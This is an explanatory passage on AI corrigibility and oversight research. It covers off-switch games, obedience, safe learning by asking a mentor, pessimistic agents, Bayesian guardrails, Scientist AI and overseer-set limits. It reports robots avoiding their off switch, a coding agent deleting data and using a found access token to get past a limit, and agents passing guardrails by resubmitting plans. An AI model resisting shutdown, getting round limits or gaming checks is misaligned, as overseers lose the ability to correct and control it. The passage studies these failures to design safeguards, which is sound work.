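A robot can also have a mistaken idea of what counts as a good result. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how this can remove its reason to obey. (CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system tries to serve a person's goals while learning what they are.)

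In Carey's example, a risky action is worth 2 to the human in half of all games and −50 in the other half. A safe action is always worth 1. The robot has a 10% chance of containing a sign error that makes it score the −50 as +54. In the 5% of games where the robot has the error and the risky action is worth −50, the robot takes that action, which lowers the human's average payoff across all games by 2.5. The other games can raise the average by at most 1.9, so no way of giving orders makes the robot worth using.

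Adding an off switch doesn't help. The faulty robot considers only two values possible for the risky action, 2 and 54, and both are higher than the value of any other available action, so an order to stop can't change its choice.

If engineers hard-code the robot to obey the switch, the human can order the safe action and then shut down any robot that disobeys. The game is now worth 0.9 to the human on average. But the robot will avoid the switch if it can find a way to. Carey tried giving the robot a large reward for shutting down, but then robots without the error shut down too. A reward exactly equal to what the robot would lose by shutting down worked only if the robot also lost something by avoiding the switch. Even a tiny benefit from avoiding the switch brought the problem back.

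People need an off switch most when other safeguards have failed. Carey therefore argues for making shutdown depend on one small module that engineers can verify, so that they don't have to get all of the system's beliefs and goals right.

Obeying every order has drawbacks too. A self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in the snow, but it shouldn't let a child switch it to manual by accident. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) compare a robot that follows every order with one that uses orders as evidence of what the person wants. They prove that if the second robot has an accurate model of the person, it does at least as well on average, and better if the person sometimes gives bad orders. People who make more mistakes eventually gain more from a robot that can disobey, although the robot takes longer to learn what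 they want.

The advantage can disappear when the robot's model leaves out something that people care about. In simulations, robots with this fault disobeyed too often and sometimes did worse than robots that always obeyed. For example, a dam system's model of what engineers care about might include water and electricity but not fish. If the engineers ordered it to release water during a dry spring, no preferences in its model would explain the order, so it would dismiss the order as a mistake.

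Including irrelevant features was much safer than leaving out relevant ones. Robots with too many features were more obedient than they needed to be, but they still learned to outperform the human. Milli and colleagues also tested a robot that obeyed its first ten orders while checking how often its model could explain them. If the model often failed to do so, the robot went on obeying. This improved its results when features were missing and did no harm when none were. But Carey points out that a system with a safeguard against some modelling errors can still resist correction because of others.

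### Learning when a mistake could be final

Most theories of machine learning assume that a learner can recover from any mistake, so it can try everything and do well on average in the long run. A good average isn't enough if one mistake is fatal. An agent with a 1 in 1,000 risk of catastrophe per decision has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of getting through 10,000 decisions safely.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) judge an agent by its chance of getting through all its decisions without a catastrophe. At each step, the agent can act on its own or ask a mentor what they would do. It never finds out how risky its own actions were. The aim is for the agent to become almost as safe as the mentor while asking less and less often.

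They first prove that no method can always achieve this. For any agent whose rate of asking the mentor falls towards zero, there are conditions in which the agent will almost certainly cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor would always avoid one. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions and makes the right action in each region independent of the right action in the others. An agent that rarely asks has no guidance in most regions, so it has to guess.

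Two further assumptions make the aim achievable. The mentor's way of choosing actions must belong to a known family that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. Similar situations must call for similar actions, so that copying what the mentor did in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Plaut and colleagues call this second assumption *local generalization*.

The agent keeps a set of guesses about how the mentor chooses, and sometimes asks the mentor at random to find out which guesses are best. This keeps its mistakes rare. It also asks when it is considering an action that it has not seen the mentor take in a similar enough situation, which keeps each mistake from being very dangerous. As the number of decisions grows, the agent's total added risk and its rate of asking both approach zero.

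The added risk of catastrophe and how often the agent asks for help may approach zero very slowly. Ignoring constants and logarithms, if one number is enough to describe each situation, the upper limits for an agent making a million decisions are a 1% added risk and asking about 10% of the time. With ten numbers, the limits rise to about 52% and 72%. A real agent could do better, but the theory guarantees little for an agent in a complicated setting.

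An agent must also recognise when a situation is unfamiliar in a way that matters. Moon's program for withholding doubtful answers became overconfident when the quiz questions changed from familiar to obscure, which is when asking for help would have been most useful.

The theory also assumes that the mentor's choices depend only on what the agent can observe, so it doesn't cover an engineer who notices a crack that the system's sensors miss. If the engineer misses the crack too, the agent can be as safe as the engineer and still flood the town. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better not to use AI for the job.

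An agent that only avoids catastrophe might do nothing useful, so *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to agents that also seek reward. It begins with an agent choosing between two actions that look equally good, although one leads permanently to high reward and the other to low reward. Without help, the agent can only guess. With a mentor, and under assumptions similar to the earlier ones, the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's while it asks for help less and less often.

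Kosoy, who had argued with Shah about whether good motives are enough, proved a related result in 2019 for a world with a finite number of situations. Plaut and colleagues note that Kosoy's agent can eventually do better than its mentor if the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that assigns a probability to each of many models of the world. If its pessimism, *β*, is 95%, it takes the most probable models until their probabilities add up to more than 95%. It then looks for the plan with the best worst-case result among those models. If every plan could earn nothing in the worst case, it lets a mentor choose. It may also defer to the mentor when the mentor seems likely to earn much more.

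Such an agent can avoid disasters that its designers never described. For a very broad range of events that have never happened, it considers a world just like the real one except that all reward stops for ever once the event occurs. No evidence so far can rule that world out, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent avoids causing the event. If *w* is the probability the agent gave this imagined world at the start, the chance that it never causes the event unless the mentor has done so first is at least

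1 − (1 − *β*)/*w*

If *w* is 1 in 100,000, a 99% guarantee requires a pessimism of 99.99999%. A less pessimistic agent can miss a danger completely. If the reservoir system assigns a 0.01% chance that the dam is cracked and a 99.99% chance that it is sound, then at 95% pessimism it considers only the possibility that the dam is sound.

The same caution applies to good events that have never happened, such as the first use of a new vaccine. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as its mentor and almost stops needing help, but they can't say how long this will take. The calculations are also far too demanding to run except with very simple models of the world.

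In this design, the mentor chooses an action instead of approving the agent's plan. Cohen and Hutter point out that people who would never cause a complicated disaster by accident may still fail to recognise that an agent is heading towards one. It may therefore be safer to ask the mentor what they would do than to ask whether the agent's plan is acceptable.

### Putting a limit on the chance of harm

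A system that checks another's actions can use similar caution. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares the problem to a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory of the world, though nobody knows who. A majority vote could overrule that person. Acting on the most alarming forecast would be safe, but it could let an implausible theory block everything. The paper therefore uses the most alarming forecast from a theory that is still plausible.

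For example, a guardrail at the dam might consider three theories:

| Theory | Probability | Chance that filling the reservoir bursts the dam |
|---|---|---|
| The dam is sound | 90% | 0.01% |
| Its foundations are weak | 9% | 1% |
| It has a deep crack | 1% | 50% |

The average risk is about 0.6%, so a guardrail that used the average and blocked risks above 2% would allow the plan. The cautious guardrail works down the table, adding up the probabilities, and keeps each theory that accounts for at least a share *α* of the total so far. When *α* is 5%, it keeps the first two theories, puts the risk at 1% and still allows the plan. When *α* is 0.5%, it also keeps the crack theory, puts the risk at 50% and blocks the plan.

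Bengio and colleagues prove that the true risk will stay at or below the guardrail's figure with probability at least 1 − *δ*, as long as *α* is less than *δ* times the true theory's initial probability. If the crack is real and the guardrail initially gave it a 1% probability, a 95% guarantee requires *α* to be below 0.05%. A theory with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right could then block a plan. The guarantee wouldn't apply if the guardrail had never considered a crack.

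The researchers tested the idea in a game resembling a slot machine with ten arms, which explodes if a payout is too high, so the high payouts the player wants are also the source of danger. They ran 10,000 games of up to 25 turns for each version of the guardrail. When *α* was near 0, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so the machine seldom exploded but the player earned little. When *α* was near 1, it blocked very little and the machine often exploded. At values in between, it performed much like a guardrail that used the average risk, so the extra theory brought no clear advantage in this test.

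A guardrail using the true theory still allowed many explosions when it was set to permit a 10% risk on each turn. Taking that risk 25 times gives a 93% chance of at least one explosion. Designers therefore have to set the limit for a whole series of actions, even if the guardrail checks them one at a time.

Bengio and colleagues leave several problems open, including how to calculate the probabilities efficiently and how to stop an agent from finding loopholes in the guardrail. Even an honest agent could find a loophole by submitting plans until one passes. If a guardrail wrongly passes 1 in 1,000 dangerous plans, an agent that submits 1,000 dangerous plans has a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

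### A predictor with no goals

Yoshua Bengio later founded LawZero, a nonprofit that is developing a design called *Scientist AI*. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) presents this design as a possibly safer alternative to building ever more capable agents. In *The Scientist AI* (2026), Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues explain that agency depends on intelligence, goals and the means to act. They want to increase a system's intelligence while limiting the other two.

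The design centers on the Predictor, which estimates probabilities. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* contrasts it with today's assistants, which developers train to please people. That training can produce flattery and unintended goals. The Predictor's only purpose would be to describe the world accurately. If an agent proposed installing a software patch, for example, the Predictor could forecast what would happen.

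*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), by a team led by Bengio, argues formally that the Predictor could forecast the behaviour of agents without becoming one. The training should also push it towards cautious, well-calibrated predictions. A summary of a talk by Bengio, in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, goes further, claiming that such a system might withhold what it knows but wouldn't lie, and that people could trust it when it expresses high confidence.

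A Predictor like this could help reduce biased reasoning. Mythos 5 seems to have misread evidence because it was trying to finish its task, and the Predictor would have no task to finish. But like the myopic system described earlier, it could still be sincerely wrong about the dam. People could trust its high confidence only if it were well calibrated in unfamiliar situations, where a mistake would be hardest to notice.

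The formal argument covers misalignment that arises inside the Predictor, but people could still build the Predictor into an agent. Bengio tells the podcast host Wiblin that new research shows how to do this without losing the safety guarantees. Wiblin also reports that critics doubt the design would work so well in practice. They worry that it could arrive too late, because other AI systems are advancing quickly and are expensive to match.

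*AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one part of a larger system that also needs independent verification and operational controls, which matter most when the Predictor is wrong.

### Limits that do not depend on doubt

The reservoir system underestimated the risk of a burst by a factor of 100. Its overseers could reduce the damage this belief can cause without correcting it. Suppose they forbid the system to fill the reservoir past a painted line. Filling to the line gives the farmers half the benefit, 0.5, and a burst at that level floods only a few fields, a loss of 10. At the true risk of 1%, the expected value is about +0.4, compared with −9 for filling the reservoir completely.

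The system expects to gain 0.9 without the line and only 0.5 with it, so it would consider the line wasteful. Its overseers therefore can't let it decide when the line applies. They also have to accept that if the dam is sound, the farmers will lose half the benefit every year.

Delay can make it worthwhile to add more water if someone uses the time to inspect the dam. Suppose the system raises the water in stages, and at each stage an engineer has a 50% chance of spotting a crack before the dam bursts. If the inspections are independent, three of them reduce the risk from 1% to 0.125%, still slightly above the break-even point of about 0.1%. A fourth reduces it to about 0.06%, which makes filling the reservoir worthwhile. But if the crack can't be seen from the walkway, the risk stays at 1% however many times she inspects.

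Each kind of limit depends on something other than the system's own doubt:

| Limit | What it depends on | Cost in usefulness | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Overseers know which powers are dangerous | The system can't finish some useful tasks | The system finds another way to act |
| Reversible actions | The harm shows while there is still time to undo it | Backups cost money and some tasks take longer | An action that seemed reversible turns out not to be |
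| Delays | Someone investigates during the wait | Benefits come later | The danger stays hidden, or waiting does harm |
| Independent checks | The checker has different information or makes different errors | Checking takes time and money | The checker shares the mistake |
| Permission to abandon a task | The system recognises that it is stuck | It may give up on tasks it could have finished | It wrongly believes that it is making progress |

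The PocketOS incident shows why systems shouldn't judge for themselves which limits apply. The coding agent thought the deletion would do little harm, so an instruction to avoid irreversible actions might not have stopped it.

The same agent also got around a limit by using an access token it had found, much as the robot in Carey's game avoided its off switch. Keeping a password out of an agent's reach is therefore a stronger safeguard than telling the agent not to use it.

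Permission to abandon a task works differently, by reducing the pressure to find a way around a limit. Anthropic's research model was more likely to accept this offer before its reasoning turned to whether the internet was real, so the offer seems to work best early on. It wouldn't have helped in the reservoir case, because that system hadn't detected a problem.

Many of these designs also assume that stopping is safe. In the off-switch game, switching off is always worth 0. But if a flood is coming and the gates are closed, a system that waits for permission to open them could cause a disaster. Engineers need to choose a safe default for each situation, and they could choose wrongly too.

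Requiring a system to ask for approval of every decision would make most systems useless. If a dam system makes 1,000 decisions a day and an engineer needs a minute to check each one, checking them all would take nearly 17 hours. Letting the system ask only when it is unsure would save most of that time but miss its confident mistakes. Overseers can instead decide in advance which actions always need approval, based on how much damage each could do. If only ten decisions a day could endanger the town, the engineer could spend half an hour on each and finish in five hours. A rule could require her to inspect the dam before the water rises above a certain level, even when the system is sure that the dam is sound.
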